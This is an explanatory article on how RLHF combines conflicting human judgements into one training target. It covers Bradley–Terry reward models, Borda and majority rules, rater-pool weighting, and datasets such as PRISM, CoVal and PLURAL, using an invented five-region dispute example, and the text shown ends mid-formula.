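# Combining conflicting human judgements into one AI training target: averages, majorities and regional votes

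## How human judgements become one training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of which answers are better. Those people often disagree, so a developer who wants a single model needs an aggregation rule, a procedure for combining their conflicting judgements into one training objective. Elections need such rules too, and scholars have argued about them since the eighteenth century, largely because two reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. In training, two rules can likewise produce different models from the same judgements. Each rule favours some people at the expense of others, which is easiest to see with disputed political claims. These are statements of fact, status or value on which politically organised groups disagree, such as claims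 about which state a territory belongs to.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. After this stage it can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B as an example. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then runs on about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Developers therefore train the model further on examples of questions with good answers. RLHF comes after that, and in its standard form it has four steps:

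1. The developer picks a prompt and has the model write several candidate answers.
2. Raters (many papers say "annotators") compare the answers, usually two at a time, and mark the one they prefer. All the raters whose judgements enter the training data make up the rater pool.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the answer's score.
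4. The language model writes answers to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point.

A rater's mark in step 2 means only that one answer is better than the other. Both may be wrong, or both right. In step 4, the reward model scores answers that no rater has read, and it applies whatever compromise it learned from the comparisons to all of them.

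Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that almost everything about the role of raters still applies in this case.

AI models now do much of the judging that people once did, but developers still use human comparisons. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, and Lambert writes that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though they do not publish what proportion of their data it makes up. Handing the judging to an AI would not remove the disagreement between people. If an AI judge works from written principles, somebody has to write them, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that combining people's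 views on those principles is the same problem at the level of principles.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

Raters supply comparisons and the reward model has to output scores, so training needs a link between the two. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(y preferred to z) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(z)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

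Here y and z are two answers to the same prompt, and r(y) and r(z) are their scores. Suppose r(y) is 2.1 and r(z) is 1.0. The gap is 1.1, e^(−1.1) is about 0.33, and 1/1.33 is about 0.75, so the formula gives a chance of about 75% that a rater prefers y. Equal scores give 50%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the result, because the formula uses only the gap between them.

Training starts from the raters' choices and searches for the scores that make those choices most probable under the formula. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If 100 raters compare y with z and 75 choose y, the average penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. Scoring y higher than z by 1.1 lowers the penalty to 0.56, but a gap of 3 raises it to 0.80, because the model then gives a very low probability to the 25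 choices of z. The penalty is lowest at a gap of about 1.1, where the formula gives y a probability of exactly 75%, so training moves the scores toward that gap. With three or more answers, the scores have to fit every pair at once. Halpern and colleagues show that under ideal conditions these scores rank the answers by Borda score, the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to another candidate.

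The 75% preference for y could arise in different ways. All 100 raters might lean towards y, with each picking z about one time in four through haste or a misreading. Or 75 raters might firmly want y and 25 firmly want z, and all of them would choose the same way every time. Both cases produce the same comparisons and therefore the same scores. If the choices of z were mistakes, y is the better answer for everyone, and it is good that training discounts them. But if 25 raters firmly want z, they get a model that leans towards an answer they reject.

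In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe RLHF as assuming one true reward function, which people's choices reflect apart from some noise. Disagreement between raters is therefore treated as error. A standard reward model takes in a prompt and an answer, with no information about who is judging, so it can store only one score per answer. When raters hold different values, no single set of scores can match every rater's ranking, so the scores must go against someone's view. Halpern and colleagues argue that fitting a reward model is then no longer just statistical estimation but a way of aggregating preferences.

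### Error or a difference of values

It matters how much of the disagreement is error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes mistakes in the data from cases where several answers are good for different purposes. For example, one user likes a detailed answer that another finds too long. Neither user is mistaken, so asking a thousand more people would only measure the split more precisely.

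Raters often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs of answers, each judged by three to five people. Raters diverged on which answer was better in 24% of the pairs, and that count leaves out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, report a much higher figure, 85.3%, but they counted any difference on a five-point scale as disagreement, even "agree" against "strongly agree".

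Ali and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them more emotionally aware than liberals did. Random errors would not follow gender, ethnicity and politics in this way. But people in the same group also disagreed. Within each group, toxicity ratings reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so knowing a person's group was not enough to predict their rating.

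Experts disagree too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for AI in mental health, traces disagreement among its experts to different clinical philosophies, which no method of combining their judgements can reconcile.

Political claims can have more than one defensible answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, then joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. A reward model that learns to prefer "1957" therefore favours one defensible answer over another, even though nobody has made an error. The same researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three accepted more than one answer. This is weaker evidence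 than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced the same pattern on about 80% of prompts.

A survey that Chua and colleagues cite is a better example of disagreement that inattentive clicking is unlikely to explain. In 2024 the Merdeka Center, a Malaysian polling organisation, asked young people about the privileges of the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples). Overall, 49% supported the privileges and 48% favoured equal treatment across race and religion. Among young Malays, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia wanted equal treatment.

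Not every dissenting rating reflects a conviction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answer questions without holding an opinion, or make up a preference on the spot. In two RLHF datasets, dropping the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that developers should check whether responses are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. This seems right, but it leaves that second, harder question open. The inconsistency they found leaned in a particular direction, so removing it changes the result, and consistent raters can still disagree.

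Whether disagreement counts as noise also depends on why the developer uses raters. According to Coyne, a dissenting rater can be wrong if the raters' job is to apply the developer's own standards to more cases than its staff could read. But when raters represent a population, their disagreement is part of what the developer is trying to measure.

### What the developer chooses

Training a model on people's judgements involves several decisions that are easy to confuse. One is who to ask. Published projects have recruited raters through crowd-work sites such as Mechanical Turk and contractors such as Scale AI. A developer may later remove raters whose answers look odd, which is also a decision about whose judgement counts.

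Raters' judgements can also depend on what they are asked. Coyne contrasts the question "Which best fits company policy?" with "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" A rater who is not personally offended might well answer yes to the second. Someone comparing two answers about a contested border could choose differently depending on whether the instructions ask for the more accurate answer, the fairer one or the one they would rather read. The rating scale matters too. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which raters marked how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each mark to better or worse before training, so a rater who found an answer appalling counted as much as one who barely minded it. When Ali and colleagues trained models on five-point ratings, toxicity fell about 22% more than with yes-or-no ratings.

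The remaining decision is how to combine the answers, and a developer can get this wrong for some group even with a representative pool of raters and clear instructions. Suppose 75 of 100 raters prefer y to z. The developer can train on all 100 judgements, or take a majority vote first and record only that y is better, which discards the 25 dissenting judgements before training starts. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects take the majority vote. In experiments by Ali and colleagues, keeping every rating cut toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Some of that advantage may come from having more training data, since there were three times as many separate ratings as rated answers. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the method is fair to the raters.

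Conitzer and colleagues give an example from voting theory with 23 voters and three options, in which three well-known voting rules each rank a different option first.

### Five regions and three answers

An invented case does the same for a disputed political claim. Five regions have equal populations, and everyone in them is a rater. A user asks a model about the claim. Of three candidate answers, A affirms the claim, B denies it, and C reports the dispute. All raters count equally and nobody makes a mistake, so the disagreement is entirely real.

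| Ranking, best to worst | Regions 1 and 2 (share in each) | Regions 3, 4 and 5 (share in each) |
|---|---|---|
| A, then C, then B | 80% | 34% |
| B, then C, then A | 0% | 54% |
| C, then B, then A | 20% | 12% |

In region 1, in other words, 80 people in 100 want the model to affirm the claim, would settle for a report of the dispute, and like the denial least. On these ballots, three aggregation rules pick three different answers:

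- The pooled average merges all raters' judgements and scores each answer by their average. It picks C, the report of the dispute.
- Pairwise majority ranks one answer above another if more than half of all raters prefer it. It picks A, which affirms the claim.
- The regional majority rule finds the majority view inside each region and then counts regions. It picks B, the denial.

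## Who is in the pool and how much each rater counts

Those three results assume that everyone in the five regions is a rater. A real developer hears from a tiny fraction of the people its model reaches, and seldom from a representative mix of them. Where it recruits raters can change the winner even if the rule stays the same. Under the pooled average, which ranks answers by Borda score, C wins with 0.576 against 0.524 for A and 0.400 for B when regions 1 and 2 supply 40% of the raters, which is their share of the population. A wins if those two regions supply more than about 52% of the raters, and B wins if they supply less than about 7%.

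Whether any of these pools is skewed depends on whom the target should represent. The people it should represent are called the population base. Every average or majority has one, even if the developer didn't write it down.

### Four candidates for the base

If a developer trains on whatever judgements its contractors deliver, its pool of raters is whoever those contractors hire. Outsiders know little about these workers, and the figures below do not show who judged which model. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, linked Amazon to 18 outside suppliers of data work, and Google and Microsoft to 15 each. According to the news agency AFP, the sociologist Antonio Casilli found that data labellers are generally between 18 and 30, mostly live in low-wage countries, and earn little for their level of education. The work is also spreading in America and Europe, where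 it pays much better. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) puts the number of earning opportunities in the United States at 200,000 in 2024, though Scale AI, which sells annotation, published that report.

This base leaves out most older people and anyone who doesn't need or want such work. That does little harm if raters only apply a company's written policy, because in that role they don't stand for anyone else. It matters more if the model's answers to political questions follow the raters' own views. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine early models with American opinion polls. The models tuned on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people, and all nine matched the views of over-65s, Mormons and widowed people poorly. The comparison doesn't show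 that raters caused the lean, and low-paid raters would be a surprising cause of a lean towards the views of the wealthy.

Users are another candidate. India now has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, according to Prabhjeet Singh, who heads OpenAI's business there (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users*). In February India had 100 million of about 800 million weekly users and ranked second to the United States (TechRepublic, *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*). Singh says the Indian figure has doubled since January, so a pool based on users can go out of date within months.

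The developer also has to decide whether to count people or messages. Indians aged 18 to 24 send 46% of the country's ChatGPT messages, according to *ChatGPT crosses 100 million weekly users in India* (2026), so counting messages would give them nearly half of India's weight. Either method excludes everyone who doesn't use the model, including people who left because they disliked its answers, so a model that offends a group may lose that group from its user base.

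A pool of all residents of the countries where a company offers its model includes non-users. It also shifts influence between countries. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* reports that the United States and India lead in total ChatGPT users, while small rich countries such as Singapore and the Netherlands lead in the share of people who use it. Singapore therefore counts for more in a pool of users than in a pool of residents. One drawback of including all residents is that many non-users will have no view on how a chatbot should word an answer, and may make one up if a researcher asks.

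A resident base is still limited to the countries where the company operates. OpenAI says it does not operate in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. A resident base for its models would therefore exclude people living in Russia from questions about Crimea and people living in mainland China from questions about Taiwan.

The widest pool includes everyone the model's answers affect, whether or not they can use the model. In a territorial dispute, that means people in the territory and in each state that claims it, and perhaps refugees and emigrants too. In principle this leaves nobody out, but no census lists these people. Someone has to decide whether the grandchildren of those who fled should count, and the parties to the dispute often disagree about that. Users seem the natural pool for a question of style, such as how long answers should be. Limiting the pool to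 users is much harder to defend for a claim about somebody else's country, even though a developer can count users and can't easily count the people affected.

### Weighting a skewed pool

Once a developer has chosen a base, it can correct a pool that doesn't match. The standard correction comes from survey research and gives every rater in a group the same weight:

weight = group's share of the population base / group's share of the pool

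Suppose regions 1 and 2 supply 60% of the raters instead of 40%. Without weights, the Borda scores are 0.616 for A, 0.584 for C and 0.300 for B, so A wins. The correction gives each rater in regions 1 and 2 a weight of 0.40/0.60, or 0.667, and each rater in regions 3 to 5 a weight of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. The scores return to 0.524 for A and 0.576 for C, and C wins again.

To use the weights in training, the developer multiplies the penalty for each comparison by the weight of the rater who made it. Someone who judges 200 pairs would still have ten times the influence of someone with the same weight who judges 20, so the developer also needs to divide each rater's weight by the number of pairs they judged.

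Weighting can correct for a pool that doesn't mirror the population. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) applies this correction to the items on which people judge a model. It weights each group of items by its true share, even when the group received a disproportionate share of the judgements, and the resulting estimate of the overall average is unbiased. Similarly, a developer can recruit extra raters from a small region to learn its views more precisely, then give each of them less weight in the total.

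Unequal weights make the result less precise, because it depends more heavily on fewer people. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which *weightflow* (2026), a paper on survey software, gives in a form equivalent to this:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, 600 of the 1,000 raters have a weight of 0.667 and the other 400 have a weight of 1.5. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,167, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,167, or about 857. The weighted pool is about as precise as 857 raters with equal weights. The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the judgements, as *balance* (2023), a paper on another survey package, points out. Here they are related, because the regions disagree, so 857 is only a rough guide.

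A loss of 143 raters is easy to accept, but the loss is much larger when a group is nearly absent. If region 5, with 20% of the population, supplied only 10 of the 1,000 raters, each of them would need a weight of 20, and the effective sample size would fall to about 215. Those ten people would decide a fifth of the result, so a single careless rater would affect it considerably.

### What weights cannot repair

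If region 5 supplies no raters, its pool share is zero and the formula is undefined. The developer might use raters from a neighbouring region instead, or have an AI model simulate region 5's residents. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, tested both substitutes with more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Members of another culture represented a community's values less accurately than a small random subset of its own members did. AI simulations also did worse than random human subsets. They varied less than the real community and matched adults under 45 more closely than older people.

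Recruiting too narrowly within a community also caused problems. On a standard values questionnaire, the average difference between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, close to the 0.354 between cultures. It therefore isn't safe to treat a few young city-dwellers as representative of their country, and weighting by country won't reveal the problem.

The five-region example shows how this can change the winner. Suppose the regional shares are right, with 40% of raters from regions 1 and 2, but the recruiter works in a language that, in regions 3 to 5, mainly educated people read. The recruits from those three regions hold the same three rankings as their neighbours, but in different proportions. Among the recruits, 50% put A first, 30% B and 20% C, compared with 34%, 54% and 12% in those regions as a whole. Every weight is exactly 1, so weighting changes nothing, and A wins with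 0.620 against 0.600 for C.

This pool puts support for A at 62%, but the true figure is 52.4%, and recruiting more people in the same way doesn't reduce that error. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) expresses such errors as a bias-adjusted effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would have the same expected squared error. A million raters recruited through that language would have a bias-adjusted effective size of about 27. The ordinary formula would give a million, because it uses only the weights.

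Weighting by education as well as region would fix this case if the pool contained some less educated raters and they resembled the people who stayed out. The developer would also have to guess in advance that education mattered.

### Attempts to recruit a broader pool

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues tried to improve on the usual crowd-work sample. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers born in 75 countries. They matched the British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and set quotas so that other world regions had similar numbers. Participants talked with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the answers from 1 to 100.

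The models Kirk and colleagues studied are now obsolete, but their tests of who should choose a model are still useful. Rankings depended on who was in the pool. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and another ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia. The researchers then let different samples of Americans pick a model for everyone and checked how the rest of the population had rated it. When 100 men chose, the population as a whole tended to be worse off than when a representative sample of 100 people chose. When 100 white people chose, the average rating across the whole population was better than with the representative sample, so a developer that looked only at the average would have preferred the white sample, even though it left non-white participants worse off.

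No sample of Americans could have chosen a model that pleased everyone, because participants picked even the most popular model only 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others. Not all of this disagreement was about values. Yao and colleagues found that only 11.4% of the written feedback on PRISM's value-laden and controversial conversations gave agreement with values as a reason for the choice, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness.

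OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries for *Collective alignment* (2025). About a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, India, Kenya and Japan. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people's values might differ. Participants had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

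OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is less informative than it sounds. The ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which OpenAI says probably affected its interpretation of the Spec. An average of 80% could also come from 90% agreement among the Americans and 75% among everyone else. The right weights depend on which population the ratings should represent. If it is the world, where about 4% of people live in the United States, each American should have a weight of about 0.12. Weighting can't add people from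 the 170 or so countries where no participant lived, or people who don't read English. Singh told an interviewer, quoted by Yang (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews, that most of India, OpenAI's largest market, doesn't use English as its main language.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the participants' rankings into proposals for changing the Spec. Reviewers at OpenAI then adopted some, deferred some and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. They considered risks that someone judging one prompt at a time would probably miss, such as large-scale political manipulation. That was reasonable, but it gave OpenAI the last word on the subjects where the public disagreed with it most.

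### How CoVal counts its raters

Participants in the consultation also gave reasons, which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released in January as a dataset called *CoVal*. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria that an answer might meet, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could write and rate their own. After cleaning, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained. The full version keeps all the criteria, including those that conflict, while the core version keeps up to four per prompt that are highly rated and compatible with one another.

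To score an answer on the full version, the researchers add up the contributions of the criteria it satisfies and divide by the highest achievable total. Each criterion contributes:

mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

Because of the fourth root, the number of raters counts for very little. The root is 1 for one rater and 2 for 16. Participants never saw each other's written criteria, so each one was rated only by the person who wrote it. If that person gives it +8, it contributes 8, as much as a criterion that 16 people rated at +4 on average. The rule therefore gives extra influence to people who write their own criteria and use the ends of the scale.

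Averaging also hides disagreement. Suppose 16 people rate the criterion "affirm the claim", and eight give it +8 while eight give it −8. The mean is zero, so the criterion contributes nothing, just as if all 16 had rated it zero.

The core version favours common views more openly, since it selects criteria by their average rating. Hitzig and colleagues write that it "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool". One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version has a criterion for including the Islamic context that explains why people there accept the practice, and another for avoiding moral or religious commentary unless the user wants it. The core version has neither, but its criteria do include mentioning gender equality.

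To check the scores, the researchers recruited 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new ones from 31 countries. Each person saw up to 20 of 140 prompts and ranked three answers to each: the original study's top-ranked answer and two rewrites of it by a language model, one guided by the criteria and one aiming only at general helpfulness and clarity. Participants preferred the answer with the higher CoVal score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The scores agreed with the crowd's combined ranking more often, on 75% of pairs for the full version and 76% for the core. On the original study's four answers per prompt, that agreement was only 61% and 58%, even though that study's participants had written the criteria with those answers in front of them. This gap is hard to interpret because the two studies used different sets of answers. But the scores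 track the crowd's average better than they track individuals, so the higher figure offers little assurance to someone whose views are far from the average.

### Survey respondents in place of raters

Crowd-work sites have too few workers in much of the world, so Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, started from the Integrated Values Survey, which holds answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. Interviewers collected the answers face to face from nationally representative samples, so the survey reached people who would not sign up to rate chatbots. *PLURAL* criticises PRISM because over 65% of its participants were white and more than 40% came from the United States or Britain.

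The released dataset covers 20 countries with 100 people each, chosen to match the national mix of sex, age and education. A language model used each person's profile and survey answers to write a dilemma, a reply the person should prefer and a reply they should reject. This produced about 500,000 comparisons. Training on one country's comparisons brought a model up to 27.7% closer to that country's cultural profile than strong alternatives did, and evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan found the trained models' answers more typical of their national values. The researchers wanted evaluators in Malaysia and Zimbabwe too, but couldn't find enough on the crowd-work site they used.

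Respondents never saw the replies that the dataset records them as preferring. This is a serious weakness if general values predict particular choices poorly, as Yao and colleagues found. In their study, a person's answers to a different values questionnaire predicted which of two values the person would put first in a concrete situation only about 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. PLURAL also leaves out beliefs about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair, because Agarwal and colleagues wanted only views on what people ought to do. The dataset is therefore of little use for the many disputed political claims that are about facts.

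Its equal samples also mean that a developer who pooled the comparisons without reweighting them would give Zimbabwe as much influence as India. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), which uses language models to predict survey results, compares this equal weighting of groups with weighting by population and with a scheme that favours smaller groups.

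## Averaging over the whole pool of raters

After deciding who is in the pool and how much weight each rater gets, developers usually average the raters' judgements. "Average" can mean any of three procedures, which can give different results for the same raters.

A developer can average ratings by having each rater score an answer, say from 0 to 10, and training the reward model to predict those scores with the smallest squared error. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this gives the answer's mean utility, which is the average of how much the answer is worth to each person. Ratings capture strength of feeling, but averaging them makes sense only if an 8 from one rater means the same as an 8 from another. Like CoVal's scoring, averaging also gives extra influence to raters who use the ends of the scale.

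More often, developers collect comparisons, merge them and fit one reward model to them all. This is the pooled average of the five-region example.

A developer can also average models by fitting a small preference model to each person and then averaging the parameters, the numbers that define each model. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed this in 2018 for ethical decisions by self-driving cars, but it treats minorities worse than one might expect.

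### Why pooled comparisons give a Borda ranking

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the pooled average ranks answers by Borda score. The proof assumes unlimited data and an unrestricted reward model (one that can give each answer any score). Suppose raters compare every pair of candidate answers equally often, and let p(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z.

1. If training raises r(y) slightly, the average penalty on the pair y and z changes at the rate sigmoid(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z). This is the win rate that the model predicts for y against z, minus the actual win rate. If the prediction is too low, raising y's score reduces the penalty.
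2. The total penalty is at its minimum when these differences, added up over all the other answers z, come to zero for every y. At that point each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score.
3. Add to each side a comparison of the answer with itself, which counts as a tie. Every answer now faces the same list of rivals, so one answer can have a higher predicted average than another only if its own score is higher. The order of the scores is therefore the order of the Borda scores.

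The equation in step 2 goes back to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied Zermelo's result to RLHF with raters who want different things.

Across the five regions, 52.4% of raters rank the answers A, C, B, another 32.4% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 15.2% rank them C, B, A. A therefore beats both B and C with 52.4%, and C beats B with 67.6%. The Borda scores follow from these win rates:

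- C: (0.676 + 0.476) / 2 = 0.576
- A: (0.524 + 0.524) / 2 = 0.524
- B: (0.476 + 0.324) / 2 = 0.400

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.48 for C, 0.34 for A and 0 for B. They get every average right and every single pair wrong:

| Pair | Actual win rate | Win rate from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 52.4% | 58.3% |
| C over B | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| A over C | 52.4% | 46.5% |

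In the last row, most raters prefer A to C, but the reward model predicts the opposite, because C's large win over B raises its score in every comparison. More data wouldn't correct this error, since the calculation already assumes perfect data.

If a developer takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting, as is common, the rule becomes Copeland's, which counts how many rivals each answer beats. Near-copies of one answer are also common, and adding them can change the winner because the Borda score is an average over candidates.

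### Broad acceptance against first choices

Only 15.2% of raters put C first, but nobody puts it last. The 52.4% who want the model to affirm the claim put A first, but the other 47.6% all put it last. A would win a straight vote against either alternative, but under the Borda score its supporters get their second choice, C. In general, the Borda score favours people whose second choice is widely acceptable, at the expense of a narrow majority with a clear first choice.

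The usual objection to averaging is that it rewards blandness. According to Halpern and colleagues, a classic criticism of the Borda rule is that answers everyone finds tolerable can beat distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. An and Du (2026) suggest in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that models may feel like "the safe average" partly because of the training formula, and not only because of deliberate safety training. They predict this from the theory but don't measure it.

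Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, call the effect "mediocrity promotion" and illustrate it with summaries of three lengths. There are three equally common types of user:

| Value of each summary | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

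The medium summary has the lowest mean but the highest Borda score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a summary with a 1-point advantage wins 73% of comparisons and one with a 3-point advantage wins 95%, so tripling the strength of a preference adds only 22 percentage points. Types 2 and 3 each slightly prefer medium to long, and together they just outweigh type 1's strong preference for long, so medium wins 50.3% of comparisons with long. Medium beats short in the same way.

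Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the five responses as candidate answers and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each one. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda score, though each group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely", the first preference of Republicans, had the highest mean value. The survey illustrates the pattern more than it tests it, because respondents were describing their own plans and the researchers inferred the values from how many people in each group gave each response.

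One argument for the Borda score is that it tends to avoid answers that a large group rejects. Nearly half of all raters get the answer they like least if the model affirms the claim, but nobody does if it reports the dispute. That seems a good reason to accept some blandness in a model that has to serve people on both sides of a border. The Borda score also never picks an answer that loses to every other candidate in head-to-head majority votes.

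This protection has limits. If the share of raters who put C first stays at 15.2%, A wins as soon as its supporters exceed 57.6% of the pool, even though the other 42% still put A last. In this example, the Borda score in effect requires A to win a somewhat larger majority, but it doesn't give A's opponents a veto. The reply also doesn't show whether C is a good answer. Reporting a dispute is informative when both sides have serious arguments and evasive when they don't, and the rule uses only the raters' preferences, which may not distinguish the two cases.

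### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons don't record how strongly raters feel, so very different populations could have cast the five-region ballots. In each of the three populations below, raters value answers on a scale from 0 to 10 and always choose the answer they value more, so all three produce the same comparisons.

| Value of first, second and last choice | Mean for A | Mean for B | Mean for C |
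|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8 and 0 for everyone | 5.24 | 4.46 | 8.30 |
| 10, 3 and 0 for everyone | 5.24 | 3.70 | 4.06 |
| 10, 1 and 0 for raters who put B first; 2, 1 and 0 for everyone else | 1.05 | 3.39 | 1.15 |

C has the highest mean utility in the first population, A in the second and B in the third. C has the highest Borda score in all three, even though the majority in the second population prefers the option with the higher mean utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist, and that no method can always recover the order of mean utilities from comparisons alone.

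They also explain that the Borda score replaces the value a rater places on an answer with the answer's position in that rater's ranking. With three answers, this amounts to assuming that everyone's second choice lies halfway between their first and last. Values of 10, 5 and 0 for the first, second and last choices give C, A and B means of 5.76, 5.24 and 4.00, which are the Borda scores multiplied by ten. If everyone's second choice is instead worth less than about 4.4, A has the highest mean.

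This substitution can badly hurt people with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the service for the majority but seriously harms poorer students, who need the information to find out how they can afford college.

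Suppose 80% of the customers are well off and the information makes the answer one point less useful to each of them, but ten points more useful to each of the other 20%. Including it raises mean utility by 1.2 points, but the answer that includes it loses the comparison by 80 to 20. Weighting the pool to match the population wouldn't help, because the pool already matches the company's customers. The raters also judged honestly and correctly, but the comparison didn't record how much the grant mattered to them.

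The example is persuasive because the poorer students' need is real and everyone else would lose little. Political disputes are seldom so clear. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a rule based on mean utility would cater to them whenever a small group felt strongly enough. In the third population above, B wins because a third of the raters care far more than everyone else. A developer might reasonably refuse to let a group decide how a model describes a territory just because its members are angrier, and ignoring intensity at least gives angry and calm raters equal weight.

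Another weakness of mean utility as a goal is that it ignores how utility is distributed among raters. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. The means are equal, although the second answer benefits half the raters at the expense of the rest. Shirali and colleagues still consider the mean the natural target for a single model, because comparisons reveal only the gaps between a person's utilities. Adding a constant to all the utilities of one type of rater doesn't change those gaps or which answer has the highest mean, but it can change which answer is best for the worst-off type. They add that the choice of target is a social and policy question as well as a technical one.

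### How much mean utility a method can lose

Real raters are less consistent than those in the table, and their inconsistency is useful. A person who barely cares will choose almost at random, while one who cares a great deal will nearly always choose the same way. Win rates therefore contain some information about strength of feeling. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much. They give each rater their own Bradley–Terry model, with utilities u between 0 and 1:

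P(rater prefers y to z) = sigmoid(β × (u(y) − u(z)))

β measures how reliably raters choose the answer that is worth more to them. Suppose β is 5. A fifth of the raters value answer y at 1 and answer z at 0, and choose y 99.3% of the time. The other four fifths value z at 0.1 and y at 0, and choose z only 62% of the time. Overall, the comparisons split almost 50–50, as they would if every rater were indifferent, but y has a mean utility of 0.20 and z has 0.08.

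Gölz and colleagues measure the damage with a quantity called distortion:

distortion = highest mean utility any model could achieve / mean utility of the trained model, in the worst case

A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. A distortion of 2 means that in the worst case people get half the mean utility they could have had. If each rater makes one comparison and there are many candidate answers, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

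D(β) = (β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

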